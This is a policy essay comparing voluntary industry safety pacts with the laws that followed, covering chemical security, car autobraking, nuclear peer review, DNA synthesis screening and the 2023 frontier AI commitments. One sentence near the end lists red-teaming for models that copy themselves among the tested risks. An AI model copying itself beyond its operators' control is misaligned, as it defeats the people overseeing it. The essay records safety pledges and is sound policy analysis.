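Companies that ask for regulation, as some AI developers have, also care which regulation they get. In 2005 Congress had three main bills on chemical security. Two would have put DHS in charge and allowed it to accept industry programmes as equivalent to the federal rules. The third would have put the EPA in charge and made plants explain why they hadn't switched to safer designs, such as storing smaller amounts of toxic chemicals. Companies objected that storing less could just move the risk onto trains and lorries. Maryland, New York, New Jersey and the city of Baltimore had also begun setting their own requirements. Companies therefore supported a federal law partly to avoid one they liked less, which makes it hard to know how much of the association's support came from concern about plants outside it.

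### What the law added

In late 2006, Congress used DHS's annual budget act to require the department to set security standards for high-risk chemical plants. DHS issued them in 2007 as the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS, and its cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, CISA, later ran them. Owners had to report their stocks of more than 300 chemicals, and officials used these reports to decide which plants were high-risk. By 2023, about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities were classed as high-risk.

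| | Association's security code (2002) | CFATS (2007 to 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | Those of member companies | Those the government judged high-risk, whoever owned them |
| What a plant had to do | Assess its weak points and fix them | Write and follow a plan that met 18 performance standards |
| Who checked | Insurers, fire officers or police confirmed the measures were in place | Federal inspectors, normally every two years |
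| Sanction | Loss of membership | Orders to correct failings |
| Staff checks against the terrorist watchlist | None | Required |

Under the law, as under the code, a company assessed its own plant and then chose its own security measures, but officials now judged those measures. The law also covered thousands of plants without needing their consent. It did not cover some of the sites that had worried the industry, because Congress exempted public water systems, sewage works, and port facilities that the Coast Guard already regulated. A separate 2002 law had required larger water systems to assess their vulnerabilities.

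The watchlist checks went furthest beyond the code, because no private company can search the government's list of suspected terrorists. They also took years to introduce. CISA began them at the most dangerous plants in December 2015 and extended them to the rest from July 2019.

### The law lapses

Congress had given CFATS an expiry date and had to renew it. On 20 July 2023, the House homeland security committee voted unanimously for renewal (Congressional Record, 2023). The full House then voted 409 to 1 to extend the law for two years (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). In the Senate, Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that the programme burdened businesses. The Congressional Research Service notes that other members questioned its effectiveness and its overlap with other federal rules. The Senate went into recess without voting,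 and the law expired on 28 July.

The distributors' association protested that Congress had left plants to face national security threats "on their own", as Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* (2023) reported. This is better evidence that signatories wanted a law than anything they did before 2006, when they might have been heading off a stricter bill. In July 2023 the choice was between renewing the programme and having none, and the companies it regulated wanted it renewed, though they had already paid for most of what it required.

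More than three years later, Congress has not restored it. The Coast Guard's rules for ports and the EPA's rules on accidental releases still apply because they rest on other laws. Otherwise, each owner decides how much security its plant needs. About 160 federal inspections a month stopped, Kinnard and Santana reported in *The US government is eager to restore powers to keep dangerous chemicals* (Associated Press), about a month after the lapse. Inspectors had been finding alarm systems that nobody monitored, badly labelled chemicals and missing background checks.

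CISA offered a voluntary substitute, ChemLock, which it had started as a pilot in 2021. Any plant with dangerous chemicals could ask for a free security assessment, training or a practice exercise. But a voluntary service needs staff as much as a mandatory one does, and it is easier to cut. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) found that CISA had 214 people working on chemical security in September 2024 and 52 a year later, and that it had dropped most on-site assessments. A budget proposal quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2026) would have ended ChemLock and cited the expiry of CFATS as a reason.

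Nobody knows how far companies have kept up their own security since CFATS lapsed. CISA has not assessed the effect of the lapse, and it no longer keeps its old inspection records in a form that GAO could use. Fences and cameras are presumably still in place, and trade association codes still bind their members. GAO interviewed six companies that had been under CFATS, three trade associations and the industry's coordinating council. All of them named the end of watchlist checks as their biggest security problem. Six companies are too few to represent 3,200 plants, particularly as GAO spoke only to those willing to meet it, but they were asking for checks on their own staff.

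When the law expired, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people. The checks had cost the agency about $500,000 a year and found 13 people on the watchlist. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have staff checked voluntarily, and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them. In August 2026 DHS refused, citing privacy, legal and resource problems, and pointed companies to ChemLock.

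## Automatic emergency braking: a pact that was kept and still became law

In March 2016 twenty car makers, which together sold more than 99 per cent of new cars in the United States, promised to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard on nearly all their models by September 2022. All twenty kept the promise. But Congress had ordered a binding standard before the deadline, and that standard requires far more than the makers had promised.

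AEB uses radar, cameras or lasers to monitor the road ahead. When a crash looks imminent, it warns the driver and, if the driver does too little, applies the brakes.

### The 2016 commitment

The regulator NHTSA brokered the pact with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a crash-testing organisation that car insurers fund. Ten carmakers signed up in September 2015 and ten more the following March, after a winter of meetings about the details.

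Unlike the European CO2 pledge, the pact set a target for each company. Each maker agreed to fit AEB to at least 95 per cent of the vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds that it built in the year starting 1 September 2022. Cars with manual gearboxes had two more years, and pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds had until the year starting in September 2025. Each company had to report its progress annually, and NHTSA and IIHS would publish the results.

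The makers promised only modest performance. IIHS tested cars by driving them towards a stationary vehicle at 12 and 25 mph (about 19 and 40 km/h). A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either test, or by 5 mph in both, so a car that hit the stationary vehicle at 15 mph instead of 25 passed. The pact did not cover pedestrians.

The case for accepting the pact was that it would work faster than regulation. According to IIHS (2016), NHTSA estimated that the pact would make AEB standard three years sooner than a regulation could, and IIHS expected those three years to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. NHTSA's fact sheet (2016) gave 2025 as the earliest realistic date for a rule.

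### The petition for a rule

Two months before the announcement, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, had petitioned for such a rule. They wanted every light vehicle to have a collision warning, automatic braking when the driver does nothing, and extra braking when the driver presses the pedal too gently. The pact did not include the extra braking.

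In a letter that May, published by Consumer Watchdog (2016), the petitioners objected that nobody could enforce the deal and that a maker whose brakes fell short would have no duty to recall the cars. They also objected that the 95 per cent threshold let each company leave out one vehicle in 20. Honda was already selling cars that could stop for a stationary vehicle from 40 mph, so the petitioners thought the pact would "freeze" the technology at a low level. They disputed the argument that the pact would be faster than regulation, because the transport secretary had recently said that rulemaking took three to four years, while the pact gave makers more than six.

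The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal* (2016) complained that NHTSA had shut safety advocates out of the negotiations. The complaint was only partly fair, because NHTSA published minutes of the meetings and consumer groups had their own meeting in January. The Center hoped the next transport secretary would follow the example of Brock Adams, who had thrown out his predecessor's voluntary agreement with the industry on passive restraints, such as airbags.

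Public Citizen's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* reported that the groups sued after NHTSA missed the 120-day legal deadline for answering the petition. The agency refused the petition in January 2017. In its Federal Register decision (2017), it estimated that the full process, from research to cars on the road, would take six to ten years. It expected the pact and its own safety ratings to bring much the same benefits as a rule would, found no evidence of a market failure, and wanted to spend its time on other rules. It also kept the option of regulating later "if it proves necessary", so the makers had gained a delay but no commitment against regulation.

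### Twenty makers, seven years

The table gives the percentage of each maker's light vehicles that had conforming AEB in the production year ending in August of the year shown. The makers reported the figures themselves. "95+" means only that the maker reported passing the target. Some figures for 2022 and 2023 repeat earlier ones because a maker could stop reporting once it reached 95%.

| Maker | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
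|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BMW | 58 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
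| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Kia | 5 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
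| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |

The pact set no interim targets, and several makers left most of the work until late. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche were at 75 per cent or less a year before the deadline, but all passed 95 per cent in time. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) announced in December 2023 that every participating maker had met the pledge.

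Publishing the figures by company let critics name the laggards. In IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), David Friedman of Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation that helped to monitor the pact, accused four makers of "letting their customers down" and warned that continued delay would signal a need for mandatory standards. Companies also had to report that their systems met the pact's requirements. By Consumer Reports' count, every 2021 Jaguar Land Rover model came with AEB, yet the company scored zero in IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) because it had not done so.

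It is harder to say how much of this the pact caused. Carmakers also wanted good safety ratings, and Toyota already planned in 2016 to put AEB on 25 of its 30 models by 2017. The pact probably made the most difference to companies such as General Motors, which for years sold AEB on only some of its cars.

The heavier vehicles took longer, and a loophole in the pact let a maker count them together with its cars. General Motors therefore met the combined 95 per cent threshold in 2023 with AEB on only 6 per cent of its heavier pickups and vans. Stellantis was the last to reach the threshold, which it did by equipping all its heavier vehicles in the year to August 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

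### Fewer crashes

The best evidence on how well AEB works comes from a partnership in which car makers and NHTSA pool their data and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses it. MITRE (2025) found 49 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes among vehicles with AEB. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* put the reduction at 46 per cent for 2015 to 2017 models and 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023 models. A later MITRE analysis found up to 60 per cent fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

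These reductions are larger than the 40 per cent that IIHS had predicted for systems that barely met the pact's terms. But most cars on the road had better systems, so the figures don't show what the promised minimum would have achieved. Detection of pedestrians and cyclists, which the pact did not cover, reduced frontal crashes with them by only 9 per cent.

### Why Congress acted before the deadline

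A requirement for AEB first appeared in a 2020 bill, then in another in 2021, and Congress passed it that November as part of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The makers still had almost two years to finish. Slow delivery cannot explain the resulting rule, although some legislators may have noticed that General Motors and Stellantis had equipped only about half their vehicles. NHTSA issued the rule in spring 2024, when every signatory had met its pledge, and its requirements went well beyond what any of them had promised.

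The pact's own supporters had been asking for more. In NHTSA's first annual progress report, on the 2017 fleet, Consumer Reports called for highway-speed braking and pedestrian detection, and in 2020 it asked NHTSA to ensure both on all new vehicles by 2025. IIHS petitioned the agency to require pedestrian detection in the dark. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) explained that most pedestrian systems worked poorly at night, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common. IIHS also dropped its 12 and 25 mph tests from its award criteria because most standard systems now earned the top grade. It replaced them with a harder test in 2024, but Stellantis was still working to the old standard when it finished equipping its last vans and pickups in 2026.

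In Lyon and Maxwell's terms, the industry's effort stayed at the level set in the 2016 text while the level campaigners wanted rose. In much the same way, the 2014 repair memorandum had failed to keep up as repair data went wireless. The makers had also made their deal only with a regulator, NHTSA, which could not bind Congress. Their success may even have made a law easier to pass, because legislators could see that AEB was affordable on ordinary cars. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, welcomed the prospect of regulation because it would leave the progress "set in stone".

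### From 12 mph to 62

The new standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

| | Pact, 2016 | Federal standard, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 95% of each maker's production | All new light vehicles |
| Car ahead | 10 mph slower in a 12 or 25 mph test, or 5 mph slower in both | No contact at up to 62 mph |
| Top speed at which brakes must apply | Not specified | 90 mph |
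| Pedestrians | Not covered | Detection by day and in the dark, with braking at up to 45 mph |
| Deadline | Year from September 2022 (heavier vehicles 2025) | 1 September 2029 |
| If a vehicle falls short | Nothing | Recall |

A car braking hard on a dry road loses about 8 metres per second of speed every second. By a rough calculation, it needs less than 2 metres to slow from 12 mph to 2, and about 48 metres to stop from 62. At the higher speed, the system therefore has to recognise a stationary car from at least 48 metres away. It also has to do so reliably enough to justify braking hard, because a false detection would make the car brake sharply on an open road with traffic behind.

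NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a legal commentary (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

In June 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. The agency granted parts of their petitions that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), but changed little. John Bozzella, the association's president, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety.

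On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. Its announcement, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), mentioned the voluntary commitment and called AEB "game-changing". The automakers objected to the level of performance the rule required, not to fitting the technology, which almost all their cars already had. Consumer Reports, which had helped to monitor the commitment, condemned the suit in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*.

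Three days later a new administration froze pending regulations. The Department of Transportation asked the court to pause the case while the department reviewed the standard, and the court agreed in February 2025. The case was still on hold in April 2026.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the one for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, with 60 days for public comment, so the 2029 deadline is still law in early December 2026. The speeds in the standard would stay the same. The agency also wants to clarify the tolerances in its tests and has asked for evidence on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking.

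Its reason for the delay is that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. But IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in the institute's harder test, up from three of the first ten the year before. These findings can both hold because IIHS gives those ratings to cars that slow substantially before a collision, while the federal standard allows no contact. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer groups and insurers, called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that the same department is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

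The delay bears on the old argument over whether the pact would be faster than a rule. Congress ordered the standard in November 2021, nearly eight years before the 2029 deadline. If a rule had taken that long from the January 2016 petition, it would have applied from late 2023, about a year after the pact's main deadline. With the extra two years, it would have applied from late 2025, as NHTSA had predicted. The comparison is rough, because a less ambitious rule might have met less resistance, but it supports the regulator more than the petitioners. The petitioners' fear that the pact would freeze the technology also proved mostly wrong, because makers kept improving their systems to earn better ratings.

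The pact's last deadline has passed, and the first federal deadline is almost three years away. In the meantime, Harkey advises buyers to check the specification sheet or ask the dealer to make sure a new car has AEB.

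## Two pacts that lasted: nuclear operators and DNA synthesis companies

The car makers and chemical companies all ended up with a law covering at least part of what they had promised, but the pacts in two other industries lasted longer. American nuclear plant operators have inspected one another since about 1980, and a group of companies that make DNA to order has screened its orders for dangerous sequences since 2009. The nuclear operators had nearly every advantage a pact can have. The DNA companies had many competitors outside their pact and little checking within it, yet nearly 17 years passed before an American legislature required suppliers to screen.

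### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law required it. Every operator joined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, later counted 27 members. The NRC called the step unusual because the utilities oversaw INPO and gave it authority to press any one of them to change.

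About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who watch crews at work and compare what they see with INPO's written standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It also accredits training and circulates lessons from mishaps, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Utility executives sit on its board, and a council of 9 to 15 people, mostly from outside the industry, advises them.

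The utilities' chief executives meet privately once a year, and INPO shows them how each company's plants did. An executive with a poor grade has to explain it to the people whose opinion probably matters most to him. In INPO's early decades most utilities had regional monopolies, so they could discuss their failings without losing customers to one another.

Bad grades also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own, insures their plants against damage and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Jack Devanney, a nuclear power advocate and critic of the NRC, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

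### Hostages of one another

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over a hundred interviews to explain why the operators accepted this. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at anyone's plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. American chemical companies had learned the same thing from Bhopal, but their association didn't cover most of the dangerous sites, while INPO covered every nuclear plant.

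The operators also have a financial stake in one another's safety, through an arrangement that Devanney calls a "suicide pact". Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the operators of all the other large reactors must help pay, up to about $160 million per reactor.

Even so, peer pressure could be slow to work. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then took his criticism to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and the company's two top executives left early in 1988. Rees regards the NRC's power to close a plant as an important source of INPO's influence.

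American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and now produce about 90 per cent. Nobody can say how much of that improvement INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and utilities earn more when their plants keep running. Jeff Place of INPO gave the utilities' staff most of the credit in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an interview published by the American Nuclear Society.

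### The argument about secrecy

INPO does not publish its grades or inspection reports. Its defenders argue that plant staff speak more frankly when their comments won't reach the press or the courts. Critics object that people who live near a reactor cannot find out what some of the best-informed inspectors think of it. Public Citizen's nuclear campaign sued for reports that INPO had given to the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them.

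The secrecy would matter less if outsiders could rely on the official inspections. In 1996 POGO, a Washington watchdog group, complained that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. With automatic braking, the regulator published each car maker's figures, so outsiders could see which companies were slow to fit it and put pressure on them. Only the other utilities and their insurer can put similar pressure on a badly graded nuclear plant.

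### A pact on top of a law

The European car makers offered their CO2 pledge in place of a law, but the nuclear operators were already regulated by law when they made their pact. Commercial reactors in the United States need a federal licence, and the NRC writes detailed rules, bases its own inspectors at the plants and can fine an operator or shut down its reactors. INPO asks for more than the rules require, and the rules would still apply if the pact collapsed. The operators have an interest in keeping the NRC from adding more rules, but they never had to persuade anyone that their promises made regulation unnecessary.

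In one area, training, INPO did take the place of a rule for a while. Congress told the NRC in 1982 to set training requirements for plant staff, and the agency responded by endorsing INPO's accreditation scheme. Public Citizen sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had meant binding requirements. The NRC issued them in 1993. Operators could meet them with the training programmes that INPO already accredited, so the rule codified existing practice and probably changed little inside the plants.

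It is now less certain that every nuclear operator will belong to INPO. Several companies developing new kinds of reactor are reluctant to join, according to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (April 2026). One such developer, TerraPower, has joined (ANS, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). The shared liability scheme does not cover reactors of less than 100 megawatts, so the operator of one would have less at stake in other operators' safety than a traditional utility does. It would still need a licence from the NRC.

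### How DNA suppliers came to screen their orders

Biologists order DNA from suppliers, which make the requested sequence and post it to them. In 2002 scientists in New York State showed they could build a working poliovirus from DNA ordered this way. Four years later a *Guardian* reporter had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a history from the research organisation RAND, describes what the industry did next. Seven suppliers formed a consortium in the summer of 2006 to make misuse harder and to lobby for sensible regulation before a disaster led to bad regulation. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. A group of German suppliers then drafted a code under which human experts would review suspicious orders. In 2009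 two large companies, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automated check that was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics attacked the proposal, and the companies withdrew it within months.

That November the same two companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol did require human review. Members promised to compare every gene order with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins, have an expert examine any match, check the customer's identity, and keep records for eight years. They had consulted the FBI and other agencies for more than three years, according to *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the announcement published by DNA2.0 (now ATUM). With no law imminent, public criticism alone had been enough to raise the standard.

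### Eighty per cent of what?

Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009) reported that the five founders had about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, "according to the companies". The announcement did not explain how they had calculated this. Other outlets used the same number for different measures. European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) gave it as a share of the synthetic DNA market, and the trade magazine GEN gave it as a share of all synthetic genes produced.

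Capacity is the amount a company could make, which may be more than it does make. Most suppliers of synthetic DNA in the 2000s sold short strands, and whole genes were a small part of the business. Five companies could therefore have had 80 per cent of the capacity for making genes and a much smaller share of all the synthetic DNA sold. The founders also had an interest in a high estimate. The estimate may well have been about right for genes in 2009, but it is a poor guide to the market in 2026.

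The consortium's coverage looks much worse when measured by number of companies. It had 23 members in 2022, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from the engineering biology research group EBRC. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite a database of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have a publicly identifiable screening system. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Zakaria and colleagues think that many don't screen because their governments have never raised the subject, and they see little active opposition to screening.

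Naming the holdouts safely is also hard. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an article from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A published league table like the one that shamed slow car makers would be dangerous here. One of their goals for 2030 is for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, so the current share is presumably some way below that.

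### What members pay and who checks them

Much of the cost of screening is the time specialists spend judging whether a match is dangerous. Suppose one order in fifty needs an hour of a specialist's time, at $100. That adds $2 to the average order, which is 1 per cent of a $200 order but 10 per cent of a $20 one. DNA has become much cheaper to make, and suppliers told the government in 2020 that screening had become a markedly larger part of the cost of short strands. Free screening software now helps smaller firms, but it doesn't replace the specialist. A company that skips screening can charge a little less, so this pact has the competitive problem that Brau and Carraro modelled and that the nuclear utilities mostly avoided.

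A supplier has to show that it can screen orders before it joins the IGSC, but EBRC noted in 2022 that members did not have to be tested again. INPO, by contrast, returns to each plant every couple of years.

Published tests have exposed weaknesses in DNA screening. Epstein and colleagues report that in a 2024 test, 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill orders the testers thought they should have stopped, and that 12 of the companies were IGSC members. The consortium called the test misleading, arguing that its members had screened correctly and knew the orders came from well-known university laboratories. In October 2025 a team that included scientists from Microsoft and two DNA suppliers reported that some screening tools could miss dangerous sequences. The team helped develop a software patch, and in a second test the screening caught all but 3 per cent of the sequences. The patch can't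 help with suppliers that don't use the tools.

### Seventeen years of guidance

The American government could have regulated early on. An advisory board recommended mandatory common standards in 2006. A group of federal agencies took up the subject the following year but preferred voluntary guidance, which officials could revise as the science changed and which needed no new bureaucracy. The Department of Health and Human Services published that guidance in 2010. Some people in the industry thought it weaker than what suppliers were already doing.

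In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research organisation, found that most suppliers were following the guidance voluntarily. It suggested that the government could give them a stronger reason to comply by requiring scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screened. The government did not impose this requirement for years. Maryland legislators withdrew a mandatory bill in 2021. The same year, California's governor vetoed a bill that, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB70*, would have required suppliers either to join the IGSC or to prove that they screened at least as well. In 2022 California instead passed a law on what its state universities buy.

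Mehta and Hopkins (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026) count 3 federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 in the four years from 2022, though their list includes reports and letters as well as bills and executive orders. They attribute the increase to the pandemic, intelligence about foreign weapons programmes, and fear that AI would help people design pathogens.

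President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a 2024 framework that adopted the Venter Institute's idea. Scientists with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that declared they were following the framework. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within about three months and to draw up a plan to cover privately funded buyers too.

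The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It is stricter than the 2024 version, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening systems and test suppliers instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, who account for an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A future president could also revise or withdraw it, as Trump did with the last one.

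California went further in September with a law that forbids companies to make synthetic DNA in the state, or sell it to customers there, unless they follow the 2024 federal framework and post a public statement that they do (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026). The law treats every "should" in the framework as an obligation. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation.

| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
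|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, November 2026 | Buyers with federal life science funding | Phasing in, with full force in October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers | Not passed |
| California | Purchasing law, 2022 | State universities | In force |
| California | AB 1864 | Suppliers that make or sell DNA there | Signed, generally effective from 1 January 2027 |
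| New York | Assembly bill | Suppliers | Passed by the Assembly, then sent to a Senate committee |
| United Kingdom | Guidance, 2024 | Suppliers and users | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers | Stalled |

None of these measures yet puts a general legal duty on suppliers to screen their orders. Some older laws do apply to suppliers, such as American rules on dangerous pathogens and exports, which make it illegal to supply certain sequences to people without authorisation. A supplier that doesn't screen risks breaking these rules by accident.

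### Why the holdouts did not bring a law sooner

INPO does well on all seven questions used to compare these cases. Besides full membership, regular inspections and the NRC's backing, its members have run much the same kinds of large reactor for four decades, so its standards still suit the technology. Federal law reserves radiation safety to the NRC, so campaigners can't write reactor safety rules through a state ballot the way the car repair trade did with repair data. And since the operators already had a regulator, they had no reason to ask for one. INPO is good evidence that a pact can last, but because it had all these advantages at once, it can't show which mattered most.

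The DNA pact is more useful for that purpose because it lacked several of them. Holdouts and weak checking weren't enough to bring a law, since both were present by the early 2010s and Congress still hasn't acted. The hostage theory doesn't explain much here either. Epstein and colleagues write that everyone in the industry knows what a disaster involving synthetic DNA would do to its markets. That fear persuaded a few large suppliers to screen, but they couldn't make hundreds of others in dozens of countries do the same, and there was no shared insurer to make staying out more expensive.

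Support from signatories wasn't enough to bring regulation quickly either. Three of the IGSC's five founders had belonged to the 2006 consortium that wanted regulation in place before anything went wrong, yet they waited nearly 17 years for even a state law. American chemical companies got regulation within a year or two of asking, helped by the administration's support and the memory of the September 2001 attacks. Synthetic DNA has had no comparable disaster, and until recently federal officials preferred guidance to regulation. Dawson and Segerson's model doesn't fit the case well, because these companies kept screening for years without much of a regulatory threat. They were probably motivated more by fear of damaging their reputations or accidentally supplying a terrorist.

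Companies that don't screen may affect what a law says more than when it passes. The companies that already screen want the law to cover those that don't. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed federal bills, and S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States to screen, whoever the customer is. Americans buy perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could affect about half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep selling there.

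These laws would largely codify existing practice, and they would have the usual problem of falling out of date. California's law recognizes only the September 2024 text of the federal framework unless the legislature amends the law. The federal government had already dropped that text when the governor signed the law, and it published a stricter replacement five weeks later. From January, a supplier that sells to a federally funded laboratory in California will have to follow the old framework to comply with state law while it prepares to meet the new one for its customer.

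## Frontier AI pledges since 2023, their holdouts, and the laws that followed in Europe and two US states

The leading AI developers made their first joint safety pledge to a government in July 2023, and California turned part of it into law 26 months later. By comparison, suppliers of synthetic DNA had screened orders for nearly 17 years before a US state required it. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any of the AI pledges existed.

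### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. xAI, which Elon Musk launched in July 2023, never joined, and no Chinese developer did either. The White House described the first 15 signatories as leading US companies, although Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British.

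The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies. The companies would have staff and outsiders try to make new models misbehave (red-teaming), with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, bias and models that copy themselves. They would work towards sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments. They would guard unreleased model weights, the numbers someone would need to copy a trained model. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated images and sound, and publish a report on every significant new model. They would also research social harms and develop AI systems for problems such as cancer and climate change.

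The July text applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. A company trailing the leaders could therefore release its best model without the pledge covering it. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own previous best.

The companies also intended the pledge to last only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". They were agreeing to it in the expectation of a law, whereas the car makers of 1998 had offered Brussels a promise in place of one.

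### Seoul, 2024

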